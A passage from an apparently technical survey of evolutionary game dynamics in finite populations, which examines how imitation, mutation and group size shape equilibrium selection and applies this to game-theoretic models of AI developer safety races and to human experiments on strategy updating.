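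The theorem also assumes that switching probabilities change smoothly with the shares. Logit choice and Fermi imitation satisfy this, but best response does not, because a tiny change in the shares can flip everyone's preferred strategy. Benaïm and Weibull note that their results do not quite cover best response.

### After the fixed time runs out

The theorem keeps T fixed while N grows. If N is fixed instead and time runs on, everyone in an imitating group without mutation eventually uses the same strategy, whatever the differential equation predicts, but this can take a very long time. Benaïm and Weibull show that a large population that starts near an attractor stays near it for a time that grows exponentially with N. An attractor is a set of states to which the mean dynamic returns after a small push. They note that the population's eventual departure from the attractor may then have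 little practical relevance.

Some games have no attractor to hold the population in place. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) studies one in which citizens choose whether to commit a crime and inspectors choose whether to inspect. A citizen who commits a crime gains g, minus a penalty p > g if caught. Inspecting costs k, and catching a criminal brings a reward r > k.

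In the only equilibrium, a fraction k/r of citizens commit crimes and a fraction g/p of inspectors inspect. The penalty has no effect on the crime rate, because a heavier penalty only lowers the inspection rate needed to leave citizens indifferent. This paradox persists in the differential equation, where crime and inspection rates cycle around the equilibrium in closed loops and crime averages k/r over each loop.

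The finite chain gives a different result. Ishikawa and Fontanari simulate 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, who revise their strategies by proportional imitation within their own group. Without mutation, the process stops once everyone in each group uses the same strategy. They run 100,000 simulations for each combination of parameters, each starting with half the citizens committing crimes and half the inspectors inspecting.

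With the gain from crime held fixed, crime almost always dies out if the penalty is either very large or barely larger than the gain. Crime is most likely to take over when the penalty is between these extremes.

The loops help explain this. Under a heavy penalty, they pass very close to zero crime, where a small random fluctuation is enough to eliminate the last criminals. They pass close to universal inspection when the penalty is light. If chance then eliminates the last inspector who doesn't inspect, crime is no longer worthwhile and disappears too.

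With very few inspectors, the outcome depends on the initial crime rate and no longer on the penalty and gain. Counterintuitively, crime takes over if it starts below k/r, because inspectors then do better by not inspecting and all quickly stop. If crime starts above k/r, they all end up inspecting and crime dies out.

The differential equation fails here even with 1,000 citizens because nothing returns the population to its original loop after a random deviation, so the deviations accumulate. The finite chain is the right tool for this, but its policy lesson is less certain. Once all inspectors stop inspecting, none can ever start again, though a small mutation rate would make that possible. The model also divides payoff differences in both groups by the largest difference in either group. A heavier penalty on citizens therefore makes inspectors learn more slowly, and Ishikawa and Fontanari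 attribute part of the penalty's success to that slowdown. Real inspectors have no obvious reason to learn more slowly because someone else faces a larger fine.

### When the order of limits matters

Adding mutation gives the chain a single stationary distribution. Theorists simplify it by letting the population size N go to infinity and the mutation rate go to zero, but under imitation the result can depend on which limit they take first.

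Sandholm illustrates this with a Hawk-Dove game, in which each strategy has a higher payoff when it is rare. If x is the share of players using the second strategy, the first strategy's payoff is 1 + x and the second's is 3 − 2x. The payoffs are equal at x = 2/3, where the mean dynamic settles. Players copy someone they meet with probability proportional to that person's payoff, and occasionally mutate.

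With 100 players and a mutation rate of 0.1, the stationary distribution has a single peak a little below two thirds, because mutation pulls the population towards an even split. With 10,000 players, the peak is narrower. With 100 players and a mutation rate of 10⁻⁵, the population still spends nearly all its time around two thirds. At 10⁻⁷, it spends most of its time with everyone using the second strategy, even though any one player would gain by switching.

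The reason is that the outcome depends on which of two events is rarer. A series of chance strategy changes can carry the population from the mixture to a uniform state, even though payoffs favor a return to the mixture. The population then cannot leave the uniform state until a mutation occurs. For a given N, a low enough mutation rate makes the wait for a mutation longer than the wait for such a series, so the population spends most of its time in uniform states. For a given mutation rate, a large enough N makes the series rarer than the mutation, so the population spends most of its time near the mixture.

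Sandholm reports an argument by Binmore and Samuelson that economists should usually take the large-population limit before the rare-mutation limit, because people experiment and make mistakes fairly often. That is reasonable for a market with thousands of firms, but with five players, runs of bad luck are common. In the same Hawk-Dove formulas with N = 5 and a mutation rate of 1%, all players use the same strategy more than 80% of the time. So a model in which a handful of developers imitate each other can miss a stable mixture of strategies even if mutation is not extremely rare.

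Sandholm proves that in two-strategy games, adding players committed to each strategy removes the conflict between the two orders of limits. Both orders then give the same result as letting N grow first without committed players. One company that would never skip precautions and another that always would might therefore have a disproportionate effect on the outcome.

The race itself avoids the problem. Its two stable states are both uniform, and under Fermi imitation either order of limits selects all-Safe.

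### Same mean dynamic, opposite predictions

Even when the order of limits is fixed, two rules with the same mean dynamic can lead to different long-run outcomes. In Sandholm's example, the first strategy always earns 2 and the second earns 1 + 2x, where x is again the share using the second. Everyone does best when all use the second and earn 3, but the second earns more than the first only when over half the population uses it.

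Under imitation of success, a player copies someone with probability proportional to that person's payoff. Under imitation driven by dissatisfaction, the probability of copying is proportional to 4 minus the player's own payoff. Both rules produce the same differential equation in a large population, and Sandholm calls their behavior over finite time spans "indistinguishable". But in the very long run, imitation of success selects the equilibrium that pays 2, while imitation driven by dissatisfaction selects the one that pays 3.

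Two revision rules can have the same mean dynamic but different stationary distributions, because the mean dynamic depends on the difference between the chances of moving up and down, while the stationary distribution depends on their ratio. Suppose one rule moves the state up with probability 0.30 and down with probability 0.20, and another moves it up with probability 0.15 and down with probability 0.05. The state drifts upwards at the same average speed under both rules, but the odds that a move is upwards are 1.5 to 1 under the first and 3 to 1 under the second.

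How much does this matter with few players? If mutations are rare, the ratio of time at all-second to time at all-first is the product of these up-to-down ratios across the mixed states. With N = 5 and Sandholm's payoffs, the second strategy earns 1.4, 1.8, 2.2 and 2.6 as its users increase from one to four. For imitation of success the product is

(1.4 × 1.8 × 2.2 × 2.6)/2⁴ = 0.90

For dissatisfaction it is the inverse, 1.11. The group therefore spends 47.4% of the time at all-second under one rule and 52.6% under the other. With 100 players, the figures are 1.2% and 98.8%. The rules select opposite equilibria at N = 5, but the difference is too small to detect with any realistic amount of data.

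Sandholm's formula counts a player among its own opponents, which is harmless in a large population. If five players meet only each other, the second strategy instead earns 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5. The shares of time with everyone playing the second strategy become 32% and 42% under the two rules, so both favour the first strategy. The dissatisfaction rule favours the second only when there are at least 13 players.

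Sandholm proves that in two-strategy games the order of limits makes no difference for a broad class of noisy best-response rules. The class includes logit choice, best response with mutations, and probit choice, which resembles logit but has normally distributed noise. The result also holds if N grows and the noise shrinks at the same time. Intuitively, these players, unlike imitators, can switch to a strategy nobody else is using, so a uniform state is hard to leave only if the payoffs make it so.

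Different noisy best response rules can still select different strategies. In one of Sandholm's examples, the second strategy earns 1 less than the first until two thirds of players use it, and k more after that. Best response with mutations always selects the first strategy, because it is the better choice in more states. Logit and probit also depend on the size of the gains, so logit selects the second strategy once k exceeds 2, and probit once k exceeds about 1.41. When payoffs are linear in the shares, as they are in the race, all the rules select the strategy that is the better choice in more than half of the states. Safe is the better choice whenever its share exceeds 17.6%, so they all select it, at least when N is large and noise is small.

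### How rare is a rare mutation?

The other shortcut is the small chain with one state per strategy. The proof by Fudenberg and Imhof applies to imitation processes in which unused strategies stay unused and mixed states eventually disappear. McAvoy's *Comment on "Imitation processes with small mutations"* (2015) gives another proof that covers a wider range of processes. Fudenberg and Imhof's *Monotone imitation dynamics in large populations* (2008) gives conditions under which a single equilibrium is selected as the mutation rate becomes small and the population large, for any finite number of strategies.

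A modeller can't tell from a limit theorem whether a mutation rate of 1% is small enough for the approximation to hold. *How small are small mutation rates?* (2012) derives thresholds by comparing the true stationary distribution with the approximate one. In most games, a mutation rate below 1/(N ln N) is sufficient. In coexistence games such as Hawk-Dove, where the best reply to each strategy is the other one, the rate must be below exp(−N)/√N.

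| | N = 5 | N = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Most games | 0.12 | 0.002 |
| Coexistence games | 0.003 | 4 × 10⁻⁴⁵ |

The last figure rules out the rare-mutation approximation for any realistic group of 100 in a coexistence game with strong selection. This limit on the mutation rate has to cover every selection intensity, and weaker selection allows a higher rate. In Sandholm's Hawk-Dove example with 100 players, a rate of a few billionths would keep all players using the same strategy 99% of the time, but that rate of experimentation is hardly realistic either.

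The figure of 0.12 for five players is too high. These limits describe how the permissible rate shrinks as N grows, and they are less reliable as exact cut-offs for a handful of players. The table shows how much this matters in the race, with exact results for five developers under Fermi imitation at β = 0.1. The last column is the average number of revisions each developer makes before a group that starts all-Unsafe first becomes all-Safe.

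| Mutation rate | Time all-Safe | Time all-Unsafe | Revisions per developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 43% | 11% | 15 |
| 0.05 | 62% | 11% | 27 |
| 0.01 | 86% | 8% | 130 |
| 0.001 | 92% | 7% | 1,312 |
| Rare-mutation limit | 93% | 7% | no upper limit |

At a mutation rate of 0.1, which is supposedly low enough for the rare-mutation approximation, the approximation gives more than twice the true share of time at all-Safe. It is close to the true share at 0.001, but at that rate the group may take a very long time to reach the predicted distribution.

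### How long the long run is

When mutations are rare, a short formula gives the wait. A new Safe developer appears with probability equal to the mutation rate at each revision, and converts the others with probability φ(1), the fixation probability. Hence

revisions per developer before leaving all-Unsafe ≈ 1/(N × mutation rate × φ(1))

For five developers, φ(1) is 0.152. With a mutation rate of 0.001, the formula gives about 1,300 revisions per developer, which would take over 300 years if companies reconsidered their safety policies every quarter. With a mutation rate of 0.05, it gives about 26 revisions, or six and a half years at the same pace. The exact figure in the table is 27 revisions.

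For 100 developers, φ(1) is only 0.00007, because the Safe share must rise by chance from 1% to about 18% before payoffs start to help. At a mutation rate of 0.001, the formula gives about 140,000 revisions per developer, while the full chain gives roughly 73,000. With quarterly reviews, either figure amounts to thousands of years. The formula is off by a factor of two even though this mutation rate is half the recommended maximum, because it ignores the further mutants that often appear in a group of 100 before the first has spread, and that help Safe spread.

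Weighing one's own options shortens the wait, but it still grows with the size of the group. *Large Deviations and Stochastic Stability in the Small Noise Double Limit, I* (Sandholm and Staudigl, 2014) shows that under noisy best response, with small noise η and large N, the expected time to leave an equilibrium grows like exp(CN/η), where C measures how much payoff the necessary mistakes sacrifice. For logit choice in the race, C is the total disadvantage of Safe between a share of zero and 17.6%, which is 7.5²/(2 × 42.5) = 0.66. At η = 10, the exponential factor nearly doubles with every ten extra developers.

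The choice of protocol also matters in small groups. With five developers and a mutation rate of 1%, moving from all-Unsafe to all-Safe takes 27 revisions per developer under best response, 39 under the Smith rule, 130 under Fermi imitation and 204 under proportional imitation. If developers review their strategies quarterly, the wait ranges from about seven years to about fifty. These waits vary much more across protocols than the long-run shares of all-Safe do.

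Black, Traulsen and Galla (2012), in *Mixing times in evolutionary game dynamics*, point out that many biological arguments rely on stationary distributions. A chain's mixing time is how long it takes to get close to that distribution from any starting state. Biologists can often assume that evolution has run for that long, but the assumption is much harder to defend for an industry whose products, payoffs and participants change every few years.

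A stationary distribution can serve as a forecast only if the game and the protocol stay the same and the group is likely to escape any state where it could get stuck well before the forecast period ends. Suppose five developers all start out Unsafe, review their policies quarterly, and mutate 1% of the time. In the stationary distribution, they are all Safe 86% of the time, but the chance that they are all Safe after ten years is only a little over 20%.

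More mutation lets groups leave their starting state sooner, but it also changes the long-run distribution. At a 5% mutation rate, many groups leave all-Unsafe within ten years, but the long-run share of all-Safe is 62% rather than the 93% of the rare-mutation limit. No mutation rate makes 93% a sensible ten-year forecast for this race, because at any rate low enough to bring the long-run share close to 93%, the starting state is still decisive after ten years. A forecaster with a ten-year horizon would do better to run the exact chain forward from the present state for 40 revisions per developer, which is no harder than solving for its stationary distribution.

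## Evolutionary models of the AI race and the number of developers

Han and colleagues' original model has 100 developers instead of five. Its main result is two thresholds for the setback risk, which they use to judge when a race needs regulation. One threshold depends on how many developers copy each other, and with two or three developers it moves far enough to reverse the advice on regulation.

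### The three zones

Han and colleagues used a model because there was little data on AI races. They cite the Collingridge dilemma, which says that a technology's effects are hard to predict until it is widely used. They took Fermi imitation from evolutionary game theory, the framework they adopted, and assumed rare mutations to make the computation easier. In describing their method, they don't explain why they chose 100 developers.

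Each developer is always Safe, always Unsafe, or conditionally Safe, which means starting Safe and then repeating the rival's last move. In a short race, the prize far outweighs the revenue from any one round, so the small terms in the payoffs hardly matter. With setback risk p and speed s, developers earn more when all are Safe than when all are Unsafe if

B/(2W) > (1 − p) × sB/(2W), or p > 1 − 1/s

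In a large population, imitation favours Safe if Safe earns more against an even mix of Safe and Unsafe rivals. Adding up the payoffs against one rival of each kind gives

B/(2W) + 0 > (1 − p) × (sB/W + sB/(2W)), or p > 1 − 1/(3s)

For s = 1.5, the thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78:

| Setback risk | Zone | Developers earn more if all are | Imitation favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | Innovation | Unsafe | Unsafe |
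| 0.33 to 0.78 | Dilemma | Safe | Unsafe |
| Above 0.78 | Compliance | Safe | Safe |

Han and colleagues conclude that a short race needs regulation only in the dilemma zone. Regulation would change nothing in the compliance zone and would hold back profitable risk-taking in the innovation zone. They measure welfare by the developers' own earnings, so harm to the public does not count. They do consider setbacks that also hurt a Safe rival, but these do not change either threshold, because a Safe developer in a short race against an Unsafe one has almost nothing to lose.

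The conditional strategy doesn't change the thresholds either. A developer using it falls behind an Unsafe rival in the first round and never catches up, so it does no better than a developer that always plays Safe.

In a very long race, the prize hardly matters and the outcome depends on market revenue. Han and colleagues find that imitation can then make developers too cautious for their own good, and suggest that regulators might need to encourage risk-taking. Part of this result rests on a questionable payoff. Without inspections, developers who are all Safe earn more than developers who are all Unsafe only when the setback risk exceeds 0.5, yet the conditional strategy beats Unsafe from 0.25 upwards. A conditional developer facing an Unsafe rival is itself Unsafe in every round but the first. Han and colleagues state that setback risk grows with the share of unsafe rounds, but their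 payoff table assigns this developer no risk. If it bore the risk, its threshold would also be 0.5 and the excess caution would disappear.

Frequent inspections produce excess caution even without that payoff. If inspectors catch half of all unsafe rounds, imitation favours Safe over Unsafe at every level of risk, partly because a Safe developer collects the whole market's revenue when its rival is caught. Developers would still earn more if they all played Unsafe at any risk below 0.33.

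### What later models add

In the innovation zone, unsafe development is desirable in the model, so punishing it everywhere does harm there. To punish it only in the dilemma zone, a regulator would need to know the risk and the speed advantage in advance. To get around this, *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) proposes letting two developers agree before a race to be Safe. The agreement holds only if both accept, and only those who break it are punished, which slows them down. If the rival punishes them, it also loses some speed.

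This gives five strategies. Developers may sign the commitment and keep it, with or without punishing those who cheat. They may also sign and cheat, or refuse to sign and play either Safe or Unsafe. Developers who sign intending to keep the commitment play Unsafe if the other side refuses, so refusing is not an easy way to exploit them. In the dilemma zone, commitments produce more safety than punishment alone, and in the innovation zone they leave developers free to take risks. The chain is the same as before, with 100 developers, Fermi imitation and rare mutations.

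Among other extensions, *Evolution of Coordination Through Institutional Incentives* adds institutional incentives and keeps the Fermi rule and the small chain. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) keeps the race but puts developers on networks, so it matters who is connected to whom. Further models add regulators, users and the media as separate groups with their own strategies.

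A recent version by Domingos and Han adds a fourth strategy, which starts Unsafe and then copies the opponent. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) reconstructs this version and reports the most common strategy at three levels of maximum risk. At 0.10 it is always Unsafe, at 0.60 it is the new strategy, and at 0.90 it is the conditional strategy that starts Safe. In the original model, Unsafe was the most common at both low and middle levels of risk, so adding the fourth strategy changes the result at the middle level.

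*Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), an overview of the field, criticises these models for concentrating on winner-takes-all races and neglecting the social context of AI development. It notes that developers can also cooperate, for example through shared safety benchmarks or joint testing. The number of developers also deserves attention, because a population of 100 is much larger than the number of companies at the frontier.

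### The same race with fewer developers

Suppose N developers copy each other but still race two at a time. The threshold 1 − 1/(3s) is a large-population result, as Han and colleagues note. For any N, the inequality by Antal and colleagues gives the exact condition. Measured in units of B/W, the payoffs are 1/2 for Safe against Safe, 0 for Safe against Unsafe, (1 − p)s for Unsafe against Safe and (1 − p)s/2 for Unsafe against Unsafe. Substituting them gives

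(N − 2)/2 > (1 − p)s × N + (1 − p)s × (N − 2)/2

The right side simplifies to (1 − p)s(3N − 2)/2, so Safe is the more common strategy when

p > 1 − (N − 2)/(s(3N − 2))

As N grows, the fraction approaches 1/(3s), which gives the published threshold. The fraction is zero with two developers, so no risk short of certainty is enough.

The table gives the thresholds for s = 1.5 and the average share of developers who are Safe at a setback risk of 0.9. The imitation figures use Fermi imitation with rare mutations, so they also equal the share of time when all developers are Safe. The last column uses introspection, in which developers compare their current payoff with what they would earn by switching. Both rules use β = 0.1.

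| N | Threshold under imitation | Safe share under imitation | Safe share under introspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 18% | 92% |
| 3 | 0.90 | 47% | 95% |
| 5 | 0.85 | 93% | 96% |
| 100 | 0.78 | nearly 100% | 97% |

At a risk of 0.9, Han and colleagues would advise leaving developers alone, because the race is in the compliance zone. With two imitators, the same race is in the dilemma zone, and both are Unsafe 82% of the time. With three developers, the race is so close to the threshold that including the small terms raises the share of Safe from 47% to 54%, compared with a rise from 18% to 21% for two developers.

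The introspection column barely changes with N. Its values fall slightly short of 100% because of noise, which sometimes makes a developer using this rule switch to a worse strategy even when everyone is Safe. So the number of developers matters in these races mainly because developers copy one another.

### Getting ahead by hurting a rival

Two Safe developers earn 50 each. If one switches to Unsafe, it loses 35 but ends up ahead, because its payoff falls to 15 while its rival's falls to 0. An imitator considers only which developer earns more, so the Safe developer will probably copy the Unsafe one, and both then earn 7.5.

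With more developers, one Unsafe developer lowers each of the others' payoffs less. In a group of three, each Safe developer earns 25, because the two Safe developers also race each other. Each Safe developer earns 37.5 in a group of five and 49.5 in a group of 100. The developer that turned Unsafe earns 15 whatever the group size, so it earns more than its rivals only when there are two developers.

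The size of the effect has a simple formula. Under either rule, the ratio of time at all-Safe to time at all-Unsafe is exp(β × D), where D adds up the payoff comparisons on the way from one to the other. For this race at a risk of 0.9,

introspection: D = 13.75N

Fermi imitation with rare mutations: D = 13.75N − 42.5

The 42.5 is the difference between what a developer earns when all are Safe (50) and when all are Unsafe (7.5). It drops out under imitation because developers in a uniform group have no one different to compare themselves with. Imitators therefore ignore the gain that makes universal safety worthwhile. The missing 42.5 is the same at every N, but it is larger than the other term for two developers (27.5) and much smaller than the other term for 100 (1,375).

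This effect was known long before AI race models. The economist Mark Schaffer showed in 1988 that in a finite population, natural selection favours players who do better than their opponents, even if they do worse than they otherwise could. Biologists use the word spite for an animal harming itself to harm another. Spite gives no advantage in an infinite population, because harming one opponent does not change the average payoff.

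In 1997, Fernando Vega-Redondo applied the idea to markets in which firms choose how much to produce and usually copy the most profitable firm. Suppose there are two such firms with no costs, and the price is 12 minus their total output. In the Nash equilibrium, each makes 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16. If one firm raises its output to 5, the price drops to 3, and that firm earns 15 while its rival earns 12. Its own profit has fallen, but it now earns more than its rival, so the rival copies it. Producing more continues to give a firm this relative advantage until the price has fallen to cost. Vega-Redondo proved that imitation with rare experiments leads to this competitive outcome in the long run, even with only two firms.

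Relative success benefits customers in his market by lowering prices, but in the AI race the same mechanism makes developers cut safety. Because of this mechanism, an imitation model with few players is partly a model of rivalry, whether or not its author intended that.

### More developers in one race

Han and colleagues also vary the number of teams in a single race, here called m, while keeping 100 developers in the population. The fastest teams share the prize, so one Unsafe team is enough to deny it to every Safe team. The threshold for imitation to favour Safe becomes

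p > 1 − 1/(s × m × H), where H = 1 + 1/2 + ... + 1/m

For s = 1.5, the upper threshold is 0.78 with two teams, 0.88 with three and 0.94 with five. The lower threshold stays at 0.33, so the dilemma zone grows as the number of teams increases.

Adding developers to the population makes Safe more common, but adding them to each race makes it less common. For the leading AI companies, population size and race size are arguably the same number, since each company competes with all its rivals at once and copies from those same few rivals.

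Suppose all five developers enter one race with a setback risk of 0.9. If all are Safe, each earns 20. If u of them are Unsafe, each Unsafe developer earns 15/u on average and the Safe ones earn nothing. Under Fermi imitation with rare mutations, the group is all-Safe only 4% of the time, compared with 93% when the same five race in pairs. Adding developers to a single race now makes all-Safe less common, since the figure is 18% with two developers, as before, and 10% with three.

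Raising the risk would not reverse this, because Unsafe developers out-earn Safe ones in every mixed group as long as they have any chance of keeping the prize. Foster and colleagues proved that this earnings advantage puts a ceiling on cooperation. The only reason the ceiling did not apply to the earlier race is that developers met in pairs, which let Safe ones earn money from each other.

### The cooperation ceiling

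Foster and colleagues proved that the average frequency of cooperation is at most one half when every defector gets a higher payoff than every cooperator and mutation favours neither action. This holds for Fermi imitation and for the Moran process, in which players are more likely to copy those with higher payoffs but do not check whether the change would be an improvement. The players need not be identical, so the result also applies to groups of unequal companies.

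The proof compares the real chain with an imaginary one in which everybody earns the same:

1. In any mixed group, give everyone the payoff of the worst-paid defector. Cooperators now earn more than before and defectors earn the same or less, so the next move is more likely to be towards cooperation.
2. When payoffs are equal, nothing distinguishes cooperation from defection except the name. Each must therefore average exactly one half in the long run.
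3. With equal payoffs, a group that starts with more cooperators never tends to end up with fewer. The small advantage at each step therefore adds up, and the imaginary chain has at least as much cooperation as the real one. The real chain can't average more than one half.

The proof does not depend on whether a player would gain by cooperating. In the public goods game described earlier, suppose three players can each put in 1 and the pot is multiplied by 4.5. If two contribute, the pot grows to 9 and everyone receives 3, which leaves the contributors with 2 and the free-rider with 3. The free-rider would raise its own payoff to 3.5 by contributing. But an imitator sees that free-riders earn more than contributors, so it tends to free-ride.

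Making cooperation more productive doesn't help it spread under Fermi imitation. Everyone receives the same share of the pot, so the share cancels when two players compare payoffs, and only the cost of contributing remains. Any benefit that safety brings to the whole industry equally, such as greater public trust, would cancel in the same way.

The Moran process also never exceeded one half in Foster and colleagues' sweep of groups of two to eight players. Both imitation rules stayed at or below one half in simulations with up to 100 players.

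Two rules are exceptions to this. One is introspection, which exceeded one half in 90% of the settings where a player gains by contributing. In the other 10%, β = 0, so players ignore payoffs.

The other rule is aspiration, under which players compare their payoff with a fixed target and are more likely to change strategy the further they fall short:

probability of switching = 1/(1 + exp(−β × (target − current payoff)))

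A player using the aspiration rule needs no information about rivals or about the payoff to the alternative. In the sweep, the rule exceeded the ceiling as often as introspection did. However, the target must be well chosen. Defectors are satisfied if it is low, while a very high target leaves all players dissatisfied, so they switch strategies almost at random. In the simulations with larger groups, aspiration produced only slightly more than 50% cooperation.

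Switching strategy when payoffs fall below a target works well for two AI developers with a target of 30, β = 0.1 and a setback risk of 0.9. When both are Safe, they earn 50 each and rarely switch. In every other state, both earn 15 or less and keep switching until they happen to reach all-Safe again. Although neither has learned that being Safe earns more, they spend 69% of the time in the all-Safe state, compared with 18% under imitation.

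Even without the ceiling, developers can still mostly choose Unsafe. When five developers compete in one race at a risk of 0.9, a developer gains by switching to Safe only if the other four are already Safe. Introspection then produces an average Safe share of 39%, and Unsafe remains the favoured strategy until the risk exceeds 0.94. The threshold is the same for 100 imitators racing in groups of five, but there is no such threshold when the five developers imitate only one another.

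Real companies might differ in how they revise their strategies. Foster and colleagues also mix Moran players, who imitate others, with introspective players in a group of eight. When contributing is individually worthwhile, enough introspective players can raise the group's level of contribution above one half, but more of them are needed if the Moran players respond strongly to payoffs.

### Developers who look ahead

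Most economists would model a handful of companies as players who anticipate each other's choices. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) takes this approach to n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to the others, where e measures enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone.

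Suppose that no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Cutting safety by a small amount x raises a team's chance of winning by x/μ. Winning rather than losing to another team is worth the safety level times e. On the other hand, the cut adds x to the chance of disaster if the team wins, which happens with probability 1/n. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives

safety level = μ/(e × n), up to a maximum of 1

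With μ = 1 and e = 1, the probability of disaster is 50% for two teams and 80% for five. Each extra team makes it less likely that a given team's carelessness will cause the disaster, while the advantage from cutting corners stays the same.

Adding teams can make disaster less likely. When each team knows only its own capability, and capability matters much more than risk-taking for winning the race, only weak teams skimp on safety. A weak team is less likely to win when there are more teams. With e = 0.5 and μ = 4, for example, the probability of disaster falls from 4.7% with two teams to 4.0% with five.

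The model by Armstrong and colleagues represents enmity between teams with an explicit parameter, e, and every team takes full precautions when e is zero. Fermi imitation with two developers has no such parameter, and rivalry arises as a by-product of the revision rule.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, more of it goes to speed, which raises the risk. Beyond a critical number of firms, they keep racing even though reaching artificial general intelligence has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explained to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she works, that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well try to win.

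*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two reasons labs move fast. They want to beat their rivals to a commercial prize, and each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates. If the total danger at a given pace doesn't depend on the number of labs, adding labs makes each one race harder. If each lab adds its own fixed danger, individual labs may slow down as others join, but the total risk still rises in Gan's calibrated cases.

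In Gan's main example, three labs take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff would lengthen this to 69 months and cut the risk to 4.1%. Gan takes the racing figures from a scenario and adjusts the strength of the contest until the labs choose that pace, so these figures are not predictions. The size of the gap between the two outcomes therefore depends heavily on assumptions, though its direction follows from the two motives.

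These models also allow one lab to influence others by changing their incentives. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a firm that credibly commits to moving cautiously can lead competitors to slow down too. But in Gan's model, when one lab adopts the coordinated pace, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the effect is much smaller than if a rule applied to every lab. An imitator, by contrast, would respond to a cautious rival based only on how much money that rival makes.

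Forward-looking firms can sometimes restrain themselves without any rule. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that observe each other's capabilities and can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold rises at a constant fraction g of the maximum development speed. Whenever the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α as it advances and shrink at rate β as its rival advances.

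If two tied firms race, their profits grow at α − β. If they keep pace with safety, their profits grow at only g(α − β), but they face no risk. Pacing is therefore better for both when the effective hazard from racing exceeds the difference in profit growth, (1 − g)(α − β). Even then, pacing may not be an equilibrium, because each firm would still like to get ahead. Fudenberg and Koh show that, of the two, only racing survives at low risk, both are possible at intermediate risk, and only pacing survives at high risk, in equilibria where firms respond only to the current state. Hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts.

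Two imitators, on the other hand, favour Unsafe at every risk below certainty. The contrast is sharper than the models' set-ups would suggest. A setback in Han and colleagues' model hurts only the firm that took the risk, which ought to give that firm a stronger reason for care than a disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's model, which hurts both firms.

Foresight does not always lead to restraint. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a catastrophe would cost every player the same, so it cancels out of their decisions and leaves only the fear of coming second. This argument holds if a player's own restraint hardly changes the chance of catastrophe. In the models by Gan and by Fudenberg and Koh, restraint does change it, so the cost still affects players' decisions. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that competing firms may deploy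 too early to gain a first-mover advantage, or too late because they are waiting to learn from rivals' experiments.

### The case for imitation

Modellers who use imitation can reasonably reply that copying a competitor that seems to be doing well requires far less knowledge than planning ahead. A forward-looking firm needs to know, for example, how danger rises with capability and how rivals will react to a change of pace.

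They could add that the relevant population may be larger than the few companies at the frontier. Han and colleagues have businesses, nations and regions in mind, and a start-up can copy a leading company without being in the same race. Concern for relative standing may also be realistic, since a company gains by hurting a rival if investors and talented staff go to whichever company is ahead. In that case, though, it would be clearer to include those rewards in the payoffs, as Armstrong and colleagues do with enmity, than to let the revision rule and the population size determine the amount of rivalry.

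Some evidence also supports evolutionary models. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) fits one to human choices in a race game, and the model reproduces the fall in unsafe choices at the highest risk. This is a modest test, because the comparison covers only a few risk levels and many other models would also predict that people take fewer risks when the danger is greater.

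The best defence of the published thresholds is that they do not depend on having 100 imitators. When developers race in pairs, introspection gives the same upper threshold, 1 − 1/(3s), for any number of developers, including two. Han and colleagues' zones therefore hold for a few companies that weigh their own options, but not for a few that copy each other. A policymaker could apply the zones to a small industry, but would have to assume that its companies don't simply follow whoever is ahead.

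## How people revise strategies in experiments

Experimenters can test whether people copy the most successful player or weigh their own options. They have people play a repeated game, control what the players see of one another's choices and earnings, and record every change of strategy. The players are usually students or online volunteers who play for small sums, so the results are weaker evidence about how companies behave.

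### Measuring the rule directly

Traulsen, Semmann and colleagues (2010), in *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games*, had 400 biology students play 25 rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma in 25 groups of 16. Each group played on a four-by-four grid whose opposite edges were joined, so every student had four neighbours. Each round, students chose either to cooperate with all four or to defect against all four. Two cooperators earned 30 cents each, and two defectors earned 10 cents each. If only one defected, the defector got 40 cents and the cooperator nothing. Students then saw their neighbours' choices and earnings. Neighbours stayed the same in 15 groups and changed every round in the other ten.

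The 15 groups with fixed neighbours made 5,760 decisions to switch or stay. At first, 62% of decisions matched the simplest imitation rule, which is to do whatever the best-paid player in view just did. The share that didn't match started at 38% and shrank by about 4% of its value per round. With only two strategies, half of all random choices match the rule by chance, so the initial 38% implies that about 76% of choices were random at first. Traulsen and colleagues simulated players who chose at random that often at first and less often later, and reproduced the average level of cooperation.

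The fit to the Fermi curve compared each student with the best-paid neighbour who had chosen differently, whereas most models use a random player. The best fit was β = 1.20 per euro. At that value, a student copies a neighbour who earned 50 cents more with probability 0.65, and one who earned 50 cents less with probability 0.35. In the AI race, β = 0.1 gives the same response to a payoff gap of 6, so that value is not unreasonable. However, fitting a single curve hides a difference between cooperators and defectors. In separate fits, cooperators switched 53% of the time when a defecting neighbour had earned the same payoff, and defectors switched 31% of the time when a cooperating neighbour had, whereas under Fermi imitation both would switch 50% of the time.

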